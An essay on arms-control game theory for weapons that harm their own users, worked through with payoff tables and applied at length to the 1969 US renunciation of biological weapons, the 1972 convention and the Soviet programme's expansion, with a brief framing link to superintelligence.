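# Weapons that harm their users: when restraint is self-interest, from the 1969 biological weapons decision to superintelligence

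## When giving up a weapon needs no agreement

In most arms control, a government gives up a weapon it would like to have because a rival gives up the same weapon, and takes it up again if the rival does. For a few weapons, such a bargain may be unnecessary. A self-harming weapon is one that is likely to do serious damage to the side that makes, holds or uses it, for instance through a factory accident or an attack whose effects drift back over the attacker's own troops. A government that sees a weapon this way has a self-interested reason to give it up, whatever its rivals do.

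On one reading, the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 out of self-interest, without needing other states to do the same. Some people reason the same way about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if nobody can control one, no state gains by building it first. Both claims depend on what a state stands to gain and lose, which can be written down compactly using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

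The usual view is that restraint has to be mutual. Jerome Wiesner, who directed an electronics laboratory at MIT and sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, put it in his foreword to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Halting the arms race, he wrote, did not look like something the Western allies could safely do by "unilateral actions", and he doubted that Soviet leaders would think it safe for them either. He added that the logic of the race seemed to require engineers to build any weapon they could conceive of, "no matter how horrible". (The opposite view did get a hearing: the same issue carried an essay by Erich Fromm called "The Case for Unilateral Disarmament". But disarming altogether is a much larger step than dropping one weapon and keeping the rest.)

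Scholars later expressed Wiesner's picture mathematically. The political scientist Fearon notes in a paper on arming that after the Second World War they commonly modelled arms races as a prisoner's dilemma, and arms control agreements as repeated versions of that game. If every weapon fitted that model, no state would ever unilaterally stop building one.

### Three games

The players in this game are two states, and each chooses either to build a weapon or to refrain. Each pair of choices gives each player a payoff, a number for how good the result is for that player. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing its choice alone. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the other does.

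*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) retells the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. If both keep quiet, both get a light sentence, and if both talk, both get a moderate one. If only one talks, he goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. Each does better by talking whatever the other does, so both talk, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. In the arms version, building is the dominant strategy for each state, though both would prefer that neither built.

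In the stag hunt, a group of hunters has surrounded a stag. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he eats lightly, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather stay if the rest stay, and would rather chase rabbits if the rest do. Put states in place of hunters, and each prefers to restrain itself if the other does and to build if the other builds. The game has two equilibria, one with both restraining and one with both building, and both players like the peaceful one better. Nobody is tempted to cheat. What can wreck the hunt is fear that somebody else will leave. (Some authors call this game a trust dilemma, an assurance game or a coordination game.)

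In the harmony game, each state does best by giving up the weapon whether or not its rival builds it. Restraint is therefore a dominant strategy, and a state can adopt it unconditionally. In the other two games, the most anyone can hope for is conditional restraint, where each state gives up the weapon only if its rival does too.

### What a private harm does to the payoffs

A single example can produce all three games. Suppose that if both states restrain themselves, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gets 1, for the advantage over its rival, and the rival gets −2. If both build, each gets −0.5, since each has spent money on the weapon without gaining an advantage. Each builder also loses *h*, its private harm. Private harm is damage that falls only on the builder or user, so a state that restrains itself never suffers it. One state's payoffs for four sizes of *h* are as follows.

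| | *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 1.25 | *h* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It builds alone | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Both restrain themselves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −0.5 | −1 | −1.75 | −2.5 |
| It alone restrains itself | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Best response to a restrained rival | build | build | restrain | restrain |
| Best response to a building rival | build | build | build | restrain |
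| Game | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma | stag hunt | harmony |

Two values of *h*, 1 and 1.5, separate the games. If its rival holds back, a state gets 0 by holding back and 1 − *h* by building, so restraint is better when *h* is above 1. If its rival builds, the state gets −2 by holding back and −0.5 − *h* by building, so restraint is better only when *h* is above 1.5. The second threshold is higher because, before subtracting *h*, building gains the state 1.5 against a rival that builds and 1 against a rival that doesn't. When *h* is between 1 and 1.5, a state therefore does better without the weapon if its rival also goes without it, but not if its rival builds.

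When *h* is between 1 and 1.5, the right choice depends on how much a state trusts its rival. Let *p* be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will restrain itself. Weighting the two comparisons by *p* and 1 − *p* shows that restraint is the better choice when *p* is greater than 3 − 2*h*. A state must therefore be more than 80% sure of its rival's restraint at *h* = 1.1, more than 50% at 1.25, and more than 20% at 1.4. Inspections and intelligence matter a great deal in this range, but a state can decide without them when *h* is above 1.5.

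A private harm too small to reach either threshold still makes a bargain easier to keep. Suppose the game repeats without end, and each state restrains itself until the other builds, then builds for good. With no private harm, a state that cheats gains 1 once and loses 0.5 in every later round, so the bargain holds only if each state values the next round at two-thirds or more of the present one. At *h* = 0.5, a cheat gains only 0.5 and loses 1 in every later round, so one-third is enough. This agrees with *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), which argues that cooperation becomes more likely when states gain little by exploiting one another and lose a lot when neither cooperates. A private harm reduces that gain and increases that loss.

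The order of the thresholds depends on the numbers chosen. If building alone were worth 2 instead of 1, a state would hold back against a restrained rival only if the harm exceeded 2, while a harm above 1.5 would still be enough to keep it from matching a rival that had built. If the harm were between 1.5 and 2, a state would do best to build when its rival held back and to hold back when its rival built, a game known as chicken. A weapon that would give its only owner a large advantage is therefore harder to give up than one that mostly keeps a state level with its rivals, even if both are equally dangerous to have.

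Oye uses a stricter test for harmony, which is whether a state would rather be the only one to restrain itself than the only one to build. In the example, that is true only when *h* is above 3. At *h* = 2, a state would still rather be the lone builder (−1) than the lone abstainer (−2). But it cannot choose what its rival does, and it does better without the weapon whatever the rival does, so dominance is the right test of whether a state needs an agreement.

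In practice *h* is a forecast. The accident may never happen, so *h* has to combine how bad it would be with how likely it is. A one-in-ten chance of losing 20 counts as 2, though a cautious government might count it as more. Two governments can estimate different harms from the same weapon. If one puts the harm at 2 and the other at 0.5, the first abstains, the second builds, and the first ends up at −2. By its own estimate, the first still chose correctly, because building would have left it at −2.5.

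### Restraint without a treaty

The idea that states can limit their arms without signing anything is about as old as arms control theory. The economist Thomas Schelling (2005) used the pause in nuclear testing as his example in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay published in Daedalus in 1960 and later reprinted there. The United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing for some time, though they had no formal agreement and the Americans had no right to inspect Soviet sites. Schelling thought the pause lasted because each side expected that "each will abstain only if the other does", and he called that expectation the main sanction behind any arms control agreement, signed or not. He saw similar habits in the routes of patrolling bombers and in how neither side jammed the other's military communications.

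All of this is informal, but nearly all of it is conditional on what the other side does. Schelling wrote about reciprocity without formal agreements, and the test moratorium is not a good reason to read him as a theorist of harmony, where each side would hold back whatever the other did.

He did leave room for something closer to it. Alongside joint measures, he listed what a state can do "unilaterally": improve its warning systems, keep close control of its forces, protect them against attack and guard against accidents. He also considered a force built to wait out a crisis and retaliate slowly, with no special ability to strike first. He wrote that this might not be a bad policy to follow alone, but that the motive for it is greater if the enemy follows it too, which makes it "to some extent" a conditional policy. Both points hold in the example at *h* = 2, where restraint beats building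 by 1 if the rival restrains itself and by 0.5 if the rival builds. The state still cares very much what its rival does, because its payoff from restraint is 0 in the first case and −2 in the second.

Schelling also asked which inventions available to both sides, such as the hydrogen bomb, Americans wished had never come along. Such a wish isn't enough to make a state stop alone, because both players in a prisoner's dilemma wish that neither had the weapon, and both build it. A state would stop alone if it preferred to go without the weapon, taking its rival's arsenal as given.

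By the mid-1980s Schelling thought that American policy no longer took such preferences into account. In Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013), Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, quotes his complaint about "matching enemy capabilities whether we like them or not". The complaint makes sense only if a state can dislike a weapon that its enemy has, and can decline to copy it. Krepon writes that governments ignored Schelling because decision makers were listening to powerful interests at home, including competing laboratories, the military services and the missile industry. Those groups can gain from a weapon that is a net loss to the country, but the simple games above leave them out by giving each state a single payoff. So a state may build a weapon even where harmony holds for the nation as a whole.

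Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, a study of how states manage the world economy, distinguishes harmony from cooperation. In harmony, actors who pursue their own interests without regard for others automatically help the others reach their goals, as in the ideal market of the classical economists. This requires no communication or influence. Cooperation is needed when harmony is missing, and it requires governments to adjust what they do to the actual or expected preferences of others, by negotiation or otherwise. In the example, two states that stay unarmed at *h* = 2 are in harmony, because each is only looking after itself. They would be cooperating if each stayed unarmed because it was watching the other.

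Keohane thought harmony rare in world politics. He observed that even friendly countries that would all gain from free trade fall into disputes, because governments protect the industries that lose. Oye, passing on advice from the political scientist Harrison Wagner, recommends that analysts suspect harmony more often and, when they see states cooperate, first consider whether any of them had something to gain by defecting. The two positions are reasonably compatible, since Keohane's doubt is about how often interests line up and Oye's advice is about which explanation to test first. A weapon that harms its owner is also an unusual case.

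Mutual restraint looks the same in a stag hunt that went well as in harmony, so restraint alone does not show which game a pair of states was in. Stronger evidence comes from what a government did when it believed or suspected that its rival was building the weapon. It also helps to know whether the government asked for inspections and whether it made its own promise depend on the rival's. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) examines how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation slow arms races under different patterns of preferences. A government in harmony needs neither tacit bargaining nor negotiation.

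### Five questions to ask of a weapon

No one has a payoff table for a real weapon, but five questions give a rough idea of where the thresholds lie for a given weapon and which side of them it falls on.

1. **Whom does the weapon harm?** The example assumes that only builders suffer. Shared harm, which falls on everyone, whoever caused it, reaches the abstainer too, and then holding back buys less protection against a rival that builds. It also matters whether the people who suffer are people the government cares about. Leaders who think little of the risk to their own factory workers will act on a smaller *h* than the true one.

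2. **Does the harm come from making, holding or using the weapon?** A danger in the factory or the store is there every day of peacetime. A danger that comes only with use is one that a state can avoid by never using the weapon, while it keeps a stock to deter others. Harm in use is therefore a good reason for restraint on the battlefield and a much weaker one for disarmament. Schelling noticed a pattern of this sort in 1960: the tacit understandings between Washington and Moscow seemed to concern what each did with its weapons more than what each possessed.

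3. **Can engineers remove the harm?** If they can bring *h* from 2 down to 0.5, harmony turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, and a state that renounced the weapon for its own safety has lost its reason. A government may also stop production and go on with research in the hope of such a fix, or it may believe, wrongly, that it has found one. Schelling warned that strategic judgements of this kind go out of date quickly. His example was a reconnaissance satellite that looks like a friendly source of warning one year and a targeting aid for a surprise attack the next.

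4. **Does the state have a substitute?** Another weapon that does the same job softens the loss from being the only one to abstain, and it shrinks the gain from building alone. Suppose substitutes on both sides cut the loss from −2 to −1 and the gain from 1 to 0.25. The thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A private harm of 0.75, which leaves the original game a prisoner's dilemma, now makes restraint dominant. A state with a good substitute can thus give up a weapon that is only moderately dangerous to it, and an observer who sees the renunciation may overrate the part that danger played.

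5. **Does a second builder add to the danger?** In the example the rival's choice leaves *h* unchanged. For some dangers the total matters. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, recalls some journalistic speculation from soon after the first atomic bomb, that the earth's atmosphere could stand only a certain number of nuclear explosions before a chain reaction destroyed it. Someone proposed working out that number, *n*, and openly exploding *n* − 1 bombs. Any state that set off one more would then destroy itself along with everybody else, and nobody could use an atomic weapon again. There every explosion, by anyone, would bring the limit closer. In other cases a single builder may be enough to bring on the whole disaster, and a state whose rival has already built has no safety left to gain by holding back. If each builder adds a separate chance of disaster, it still has some.

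## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969

The US government has released much of its extensive record of the decision to give up biological weapons. Readers can work out from it what officials thought they would gain and lose, and how much they worried about danger to their own side. A biological weapon spreads a living agent, such as a bacterium or a virus, to infect people, animals or crops. The United States had worked on such weapons since the Second World War, and on chemical weapons, which poison people directly, since the First.

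### The review

*US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) reviewed the country's chemical and biological weapons programmes. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group prepared it for the National Security Council (NSC), where the president meets his senior foreign policy and defence officials. The biological arsenal was small. The armed forces had eight aircraft spray devices for biological agents, no missiles to carry them and no large stock of dry agent for use against people. The biological programme cost $36.4 million a year, most of it for research. The government planned to spend $172 million on chemical warfare, including tear gas and herbicides for Vietnam.

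Melvin Laird, Richard Nixon's secretary of defence, asked for a review. On 30 April 1969 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that he was increasingly worried about the programmes' structure, national policy and the government's "public posture". He had reason to worry about public posture, because there had been a series of accidents since early 1968, other countries were criticising the use of tear gas in Vietnam, and members of Congress were proposing restrictions.

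Kissinger shared Laird's concern and recommended a study to Nixon on 23 May. He ordered it in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, or NSSM 59 (Kissinger, 1969). He told the agencies to examine the threat, the circumstances in which the weapons might be useful, research, arms control, allies, the law, cost, "environmental control" and public affairs. He did not list danger to American troops or civilians separately.

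The report was due on 5 September. Spiers, who chaired the group writing it, told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Political-Military Affairs* that the Defense Department wanted another month, at Laird's request, to settle its own position. Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October, according to the State Department's official guide to the papers, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

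### Four options and one dissent

By November the agencies had narrowed the biological question to four options. Kissinger set them out for Nixon in a memorandum on 17 November, which Mauroni (2014) reprints in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*. The United States could keep a full arsenal, keep only incapacitating agents, which make people ill for days and usually do not kill them, or give up the weapons but continue research for both attack and defence. The fourth option was to limit itself to research for defence, with just enough offensive work to guard against surprise. "All agencies, except the Joint Chiefs, support Option 4," Kissinger wrote, and he recommended it himself.

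The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted to keep the weapons. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, told the NSC on 18 November that the arsenal's main value was deterrence. Without it, the United States would have to answer a biological attack with a massive conventional attack or with nuclear weapons, and a nuclear reply could escalate. The existing stock came to pounds rather than tons, but the plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could go into production within 30 days. If the government closed it, reopening would take two to three years. Keeping these options cost about $7 million a year.

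Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who had spoken for the Chiefs at a lower-level meeting on 30 October, had two further arguments. If a strict treaty limited nuclear arms, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. Incapacitating agents might also help troops to take an island, because one of them would give people there a high fever within two to four days that would last a week or more. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, pointed out that there was little data on effectiveness even for an island. (Kissinger later told the NSC that the incapacitating agents in stock were lethal "to anyone without two nurses".)

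Kissinger chaired that earlier meeting, of the NSC's Review Group, which lasted ninety minutes. According to the minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (National Security Council, 1969), he asked why the country would need biological weapons if it used nuclear ones. Vannoy said that it would depend on how much destruction the country wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger then asked whether anyone could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy answered that "the population could be prepared".

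Nixon opened the NSC meeting of 18 November by saying that the subject was difficult and unpleasant and that they had little real knowledge of it. Laird wanted to renounce biological warfare but continue research and immunisation. Wheeler gave some ground, saying that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal defensive research programme. William Rogers, the secretary of state, said there wasn't really much disagreement.

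### No condition on Moscow

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35, set out Nixon's decisions on 25 November. The United States would renounce all biological warfare, lethal or not, and confine its programme to defensive research. Laird would recommend what to do with the stocks. NSDM 35 did not make any of this conditional on Soviet conduct, and none of the four options in Kissinger's memorandum had included such a condition. Nixon announced the decision the same day. He had considered that a rival might keep building such weapons, and said that the decision would not leave the country vulnerable to surprise by "an enemy who does not observe these rational restraints".

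In the same memorandum, Nixon decided that the United States would keep its chemical weapons to deter others and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Among the arguments for keeping them, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had written that eliminating them unilaterally would remove "a major bargaining lever". It made no such argument for keeping biological weapons.

American officials did set conditions for supporting a treaty. In July, Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons that did not provide for inspections of suspect sites, and Kissinger advised Nixon to support it only in principle until the government was satisfied about verification. The Soviet Union, like most members of the disarmament conference in Geneva, objected to treating biological and chemical weapons separately, and in September it offered a draft treaty covering both. The United States separated them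 anyway. If it had meant to trade its arsenal for a Soviet promise, it would probably have kept the weapons until talks began.

How much this proves depends on what the Americans thought the Soviets were doing, and they were unsure. The intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviet Union had all the means to develop an offensive force, and they had evidence of its interest in various agents. But Edward Proctor of the CIA told the Review Group that he had no information on Soviet plans. Kissinger recalled that a Czech chemist had told him of a major effort, though it was unclear whether it was chemical or biological. Wheeler told the NSC, "We don't know what the Soviets have, but they are interested." Nixon thus gave up the weapons while suspecting that the Soviets might have them. That is good evidence of unconditional restraint, though it would be stronger if he had known they had an arsenal.

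### Four kinds of reason

Some of the reasons officials recorded concerned harm that the user could not contain. In a summary for the Review Group, the National Security Council staff called biological agents "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could confidently confine the effects even to a large target area, and "relatively unreliable", because the effects were hard to predict. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, told the council that nobody knew how the agents would spread and that they could cause epidemics. Nixon put this reason first in his public statement, saying that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might produce global epidemics and damage the health of future generations.

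None of these remarks is about American soldiers or allies falling ill from an American weapon. Kissinger's question about Europe comes closest, but it concerns an epidemic that starts on the allied side and spreads toward the Soviet side. The global epidemic that Nixon described would harm all sides.

Officials said more about how little military use the weapons had. DuBridge estimated that the effects of an attack might take two weeks to appear, and that retaliation would then take another two. The NSC staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility", and that incapacitating ones were useful only in a first strike against an unprepared, unsophisticated enemy who could not escalate. The staff still thought that a clandestine attack could kill a large part of the American population. Henry Loomis, of the United States Information Agency, told the Review Group that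 American experiments suggested the weapons would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building.

A third reason to give up biological weapons was that the United States had nuclear ones. The staff wrote that lethal biological agents would probably be redundant in an all-out exchange, and Kissinger's memorandum included the view that the nuclear deterrent already deterred their strategic use. Mauroni calls this reason popular but insufficient. He asks whether the United States, unable to reply in kind, would automatically escalate to nuclear weapons if an enemy used disease against American forces. His objection has some force, and DuBridge thought it better to turn to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones. But biological weapons that take weeks to work would be a poor intermediate response between conventional and nuclear weapons, and the United States kept its chemical weapons,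 which act quickly.

The remaining reasons concerned how other people would react. The NSC staff judged that the political damage from a full arsenal "would be unacceptable". Most nations, including most allies, would have considered the first use of incapacitating agents illegal. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the government had no settled position. Laird told Kissinger on the telephone that people could support biological research but not biological warfare. He also told the NSC that people who opposed biological weapons went on to oppose chemical ones, so he wanted the two treated separately to protect the chemical arsenal.

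Proliferation has a smaller place in the record than one might expect. The interagency group did not list it among the arguments against a lethal arsenal, though it noted that even a state with a limited industrial base could make crude biological weapons cheaply. Everyone at the Review Group agreed that a country could acquire them before it could acquire nuclear weapons. Both points seem to give a nuclear power a reason to discourage everyone from taking them up, but on arms control the interagency group said only that keeping a lethal arsenal would limit American flexibility.

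### The American payoffs

No official drew up a payoff table, but the views of the agencies that supported Option 4 imply the ranking below, where 4 is the best result for the United States and 1 is the worst.

| | Soviet Union forgoes | Soviet Union builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States forgoes** | 4: neither side has the weapon, and Washington gains diplomatic credit | 2: exposed to Soviet attack, with nuclear and chemical weapons to reply |
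| **United States keeps** | 3: sole owner of a weapon with little use, at a political cost | 1: just as exposed, and still paying the political cost |

The choice depends only on comparisons within a column. In the left-hand column the Soviets have no biological weapons to deter, so the arsenal is worth keeping only for a first strike. Washington had already ruled out striking first with lethal agents, and the agencies foresaw that doing so with incapacitating ones would bring legal and political trouble. The weapons' low usefulness and the reactions of others make "forgo" the better choice, and the danger of uncontrolled spread strengthens the case for it.

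The right-hand column is harder, because a state might want a weapon just because its rival has it. The NSC staff wrote that the threat did not require an actual capability, because the military usefulness of the weapons was as doubtful for retaliation as for first use. An American stock could not have treated the victims of a Soviet attack or stopped one in progress. It could only have helped by deterring an attack beforehand, and the agencies relied on nuclear weapons for that. "Forgo" is therefore the better choice in this column too.

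The Chiefs ranked the results in each column in the opposite order. They thought that if the Soviets built biological weapons, an American arsenal would deter an attack and give a president an alternative to launching nuclear missiles. If the Soviets held back, the arsenal could still help troops land on an island. Without that use, the Chiefs' preferences would have been those of a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Vannoy told the Review Group that, without inspections on the ground, the United States had "zero capability" of telling whether another country was producing the weapons. If he was right, then without such inspections the United States could never be sure enough of Soviet restraint to give up its own weapons.

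### Taking the danger away

Let *g* be the weapon's military worth to the state that has it, *c* its expense and diplomatic drawbacks, and *h* the private harm. Keeping the weapon is worthwhile only if *g* is greater than *c* + *h*. In the first section's example, *g* was at least 1, so only a large *h* could make restraint dominant. The agencies that favoured Option 4 thought *g* was close to zero in both columns. If *g* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.3, restraint is better by 0.2 whatever the rival does, even if the weapon is perfectly safe for its owner. A private harm of 2 would increase the lead to 2.2 without changing the choice.

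Most of *c* was political rather than financial. Ending production and restocking would save about $7 million a year, roughly a fifth of the programme's cost, and research would continue. The value of *c* might have been lower in the right-hand column, because the public would probably have minded an American arsenal less if a Soviet one had come to light. Restraint was therefore less secure in that column and depended more on the judgement that the weapons would not deter.

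The papers contain something close to a test of the self-harm reading. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group listed the arguments against lethal and incapacitating agents separately. Uncertain control is the first argument against lethal agents but is missing from the list for incapacitating ones, where the group cited their questionable value as a deterrent, international law, and the risk that an enemy would see no difference between the two kinds. The agencies rejected both kinds. The test is imperfect because Kissinger's notes for the Review Group, in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, describe the controllability of both as questionable. Still, the group made its case against incapacitating agents without mentioning control.

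Nixon's handling of chemical weapons also suggests that danger to Americans was not the main consideration. The domestic controversy that worried the government was over the transport and storage of chemical agents, so he would have given those weapons up first if that danger had mattered most. Instead, he kept them while engineers worked on a safer design.

In December the question came up again for toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms and do not spread from person to person. Michael Guhin of the NSC staff advised Kissinger to decide the size of the toxin programme by asking how useful toxins were as chemical weapons and whether stockpiling them contributed to national security, which were questions about *g*.

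Uncontrollability also makes a weapon less useful. A commander cannot plan around a disease whose spread he cannot predict, even if his own soldiers are immune. The National Security Council staff gave three reasons why biological weapons lacked military value: they were unreliable and uncontrollable, they would be redundant in a nuclear exchange, and a counterattack with them would take effect only after a delay. A controllable agent would have been both safer and more useful, so removing the danger raises *g* as well as lowering *h*. But it would still have been redundant and slow, and the political damage would have remained.

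The decision would therefore probably have stood without the self-harm reason. The United States did not need biological weapons and had barely stocked them, so on the majority's view the game was harmony, though not for the reason Nixon put first in public. At the NSC meeting he had asked for a positive statement that would show "the right leadership", and a warning about global epidemics suited that purpose better than a remark about incubation periods. The secret papers also contain doubts about control, so he had not invented them for the statement.

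### Setting an example, and keeping a hedge

Nixon also called the decision "an initiative toward peace" and hoped that the example would improve relations between nations. This hope is consistent with conditional restraint, in which he stopped in order to get others to stop, but it is also consistent with harmony. As the top row of the table shows, a state in harmony still prefers that its rival not have the weapon, so it can hope for imitation even though it would give up the weapon anyway.

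Officials' private remarks suggest that they saw imitation by other countries as a bonus. Philip Farley, deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the NSC that it had to decide the security requirements first. At the Review Group, Richard Pedersen of the State Department had reasoned that the United States could limit itself unilaterally and then argue for the treaty "for what we would get out of it". The interagency report likewise argued that, if the United States kept only a research programme, the British convention would endanger its security no more than having no agreement at all, and might inhibit other countries. In Keohane's terms this is harmony, since the Americans would have adjusted their own policy in any case, with an attempt at cooperation added afterwards.

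Kissinger made a stranger remark at the Review Group. He thought that the low priority of the biological programme was itself "a form of tacit arms control", because attention from the top sometimes brings higher priorities with it. On that view an announcement carried a small risk, since it could lead other governments to take a neglected weapon more seriously. (It could also have worked the other way. He noted in the same discussion that others might not know that the United States had limited itself unless it told them.)

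The defensive research is the best evidence that Washington was not entirely sure of its choice. NSDM 35 allows research into offensive aspects of biological agents where this is necessary for defence, and the agencies had struggled to define the limits of such research. Vannoy thought purely defensive research was pointless because testing a defence requires a weapon. McRae suggested leaving out engineering development, the work that turns an agent into something a factory can produce quickly. Proctor said the defensive programme would not prepare for mass production.

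Defensive research by itself is consistent with harmony, since it makes the top right-hand cell of the table less bad without requiring an arsenal. The ability to restart production is worth having only if *g* might rise, for example because an enemy made a breakthrough or a treaty cut nuclear arsenals. According to Kissinger's notes for the Review Group, with a research base and the existing plant in readiness, the country "could move quickly to produce agents for offensive use". NSDM 35 did not settle the future of Pine Bluff, although the NSC staff had warned that such questions would affect whether anyone believed the programme was purely defensive.

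The hedge also made the example harder to interpret. Kissinger told the Review Group that, without an obtrusive inspection, Americans could not tell whether a foreign plant was making biological weapons, let alone whether its purpose was offensive or defensive. Foreign governments had the same difficulty judging American laboratories.

### The five questions

1. **Whom does the weapon harm?** Officials in 1969 described a shared harm, an epidemic that might cross any border. They wrote almost nothing about private harm to the United States. Nor did they estimate the chance of an epidemic, so there is no figure to put in place of *h*.

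2. **Does the harm come from making, holding or using the weapon?** They were worried about use. Storage was mainly a nuisance, because biological agents decay, and the stock of wheat rust, a crop disease, needed 16 new tons a year at a cost of $800,000. But the Chiefs' plan to keep the weapons as a deterrent would largely have avoided that danger, so uncontrollable spread explains a promise never to use them better than it explains destroying them. For that step the low value of the arsenal as a deterrent is the better explanation.

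3. **Can engineers remove the harm?** They might have removed some of it. A footnote in the interagency report claims that tests so far had shown biological agents to be controllable except in a strategic attack, though they needed large safety zones. Vannoy's plan to prepare the population would have meant protecting people in advance, and the same report admits that there was no effective way to do this against a large attack or one with several agents.

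4. **Does the state have a substitute?** It had two, nuclear and chemical weapons, and this is the answer that did most to make restraint safe. A state with neither would have reached a different table. Vannoy's warning about a nuclear treaty also implies that the United States could give up biological weapons more easily while it kept a large nuclear arsenal.

5. **Does a second builder add to the danger?** Each state that makes such weapons adds its own chance of starting an epidemic, so American restraint removed one source and left the Soviet one. The NSC staff thought that there was little the country could do about a clandestine attack beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices. An American arsenal would not have made that attack any less deadly.

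## The Soviet programme and the unverified treaty of 1972

Nixon gave up biological weapons without knowing whether the Soviet Union had any. It did, and within about two years its leaders decided to build a far larger programme, while their diplomats were negotiating a treaty to ban it. The Soviet Union kept building for the next two decades while the United States held back.

### A ban without inspectors

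The treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, grew out of the British proposal of 1969. The Soviet Union did not drop its demand to include chemical weapons until 30 March 1971. The American and Soviet delegates, who jointly chaired the disarmament conference in Geneva, then worked out a common text. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

The U.S. State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* reproduces the text with a short history of the talks. Members promise never to make, keep or obtain biological agents or toxins in kinds or amounts that peaceful work cannot justify, or any weapon for delivering them. Members had nine months to destroy what they held, but the convention set up no body to check that they did. A member with doubts can consult the others or, if it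 finds another in breach, complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The General Assembly commended the text by 110 votes to none, but France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls were inadequate.

Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that American and Soviet negotiators deleted on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. The American papers of 1969 describe a British draft that already lacked inspections of suspect sites, so he may overstate what the negotiators took out. Losing the research ban still mattered, because a laboratory could legally study dangerous agents and outsiders had to guess its purpose.

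When the government asked the Senate to approve the convention in December 1974, Iklé conceded in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* that it was difficult to verify compliance in countries with relatively closed societies, but he recommended joining anyway. He said the military usefulness of the weapons was "dubious at best", so the United States would give up no worthwhile option and verification was "therefore less important". He added that the weapons were morally repugnant and that wide membership might discourage a secret competition in biology. He also warned senators not to treat the convention as a precedent for limits on other arms, where these special conditions might not hold.

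### What a signature without inspections reveals

Iklé's reasoning suggests that a state signs a ban it cannot verify when it neither wants the weapon nor much fears the rival's. In a stag hunt, a state needs inspections because a promise alone gives it little confidence that its rival will hold back. In a harmony game, a state would go without the weapon anyway, so it loses nothing by signing.

American policy on chemical weapons is a good check, because the same officials faced the same closed society, but they valued these weapons and had kept them. In this case they did worry about verification. In 1972 Nixon ordered a review of the American position on a chemical treaty, with a focus on methods of verification. According to the State Department summaries, Kissinger wrote "How could we monitor?" beside an option to ban production and transfer. During the same review, *Memorandum From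 the Deputy Secretary of State (Rush)* proposed that the United States renounce production on its own at an early date, but called for treaty limits to come "with appropriate provisions for verification".

The inference is too strong about fear, though. Officials in 1969 did fear a clandestine biological attack, but they doubted that an American stock would prevent one. A state can fear a rival's weapon and still sign a treaty banning it if it thinks having the same weapon would not help.

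The inference also leaves out states that sign intending to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does best if it alone builds the weapon. A state that plans to do so has good reason to sign a ban that nobody can enforce, since its signature may help to keep others unarmed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty on the same day as the United States. An uninspected treaty attracts both states that don't want the weapon and states that plan to have it secretly, but it deters honest states that would restrain themselves only if they could be sure their rivals would too.

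### The expansion

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s the work was stagnating, and Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later joined the programme, claimed the military command considered closing the programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives two probable causes. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had overtaken biological ones, and Soviet biology had not recovered from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who persuaded Stalin and then Khrushchev to suppress genetics. So a few years before the treaty, Soviet generals doubted biological weapons for much the same reasons as American officials.

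The leadership then decided to expand the programme. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971, and Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971, about when the General Assembly was commending the convention. The new programme was to use genetic engineering, the insertion of genes from one organism into another, which Western laboratories were then inventing. Its civilian part, Biopreparat, officially belonged to the pharmaceutical and microbiological industry but reported to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, the military's central planning body.

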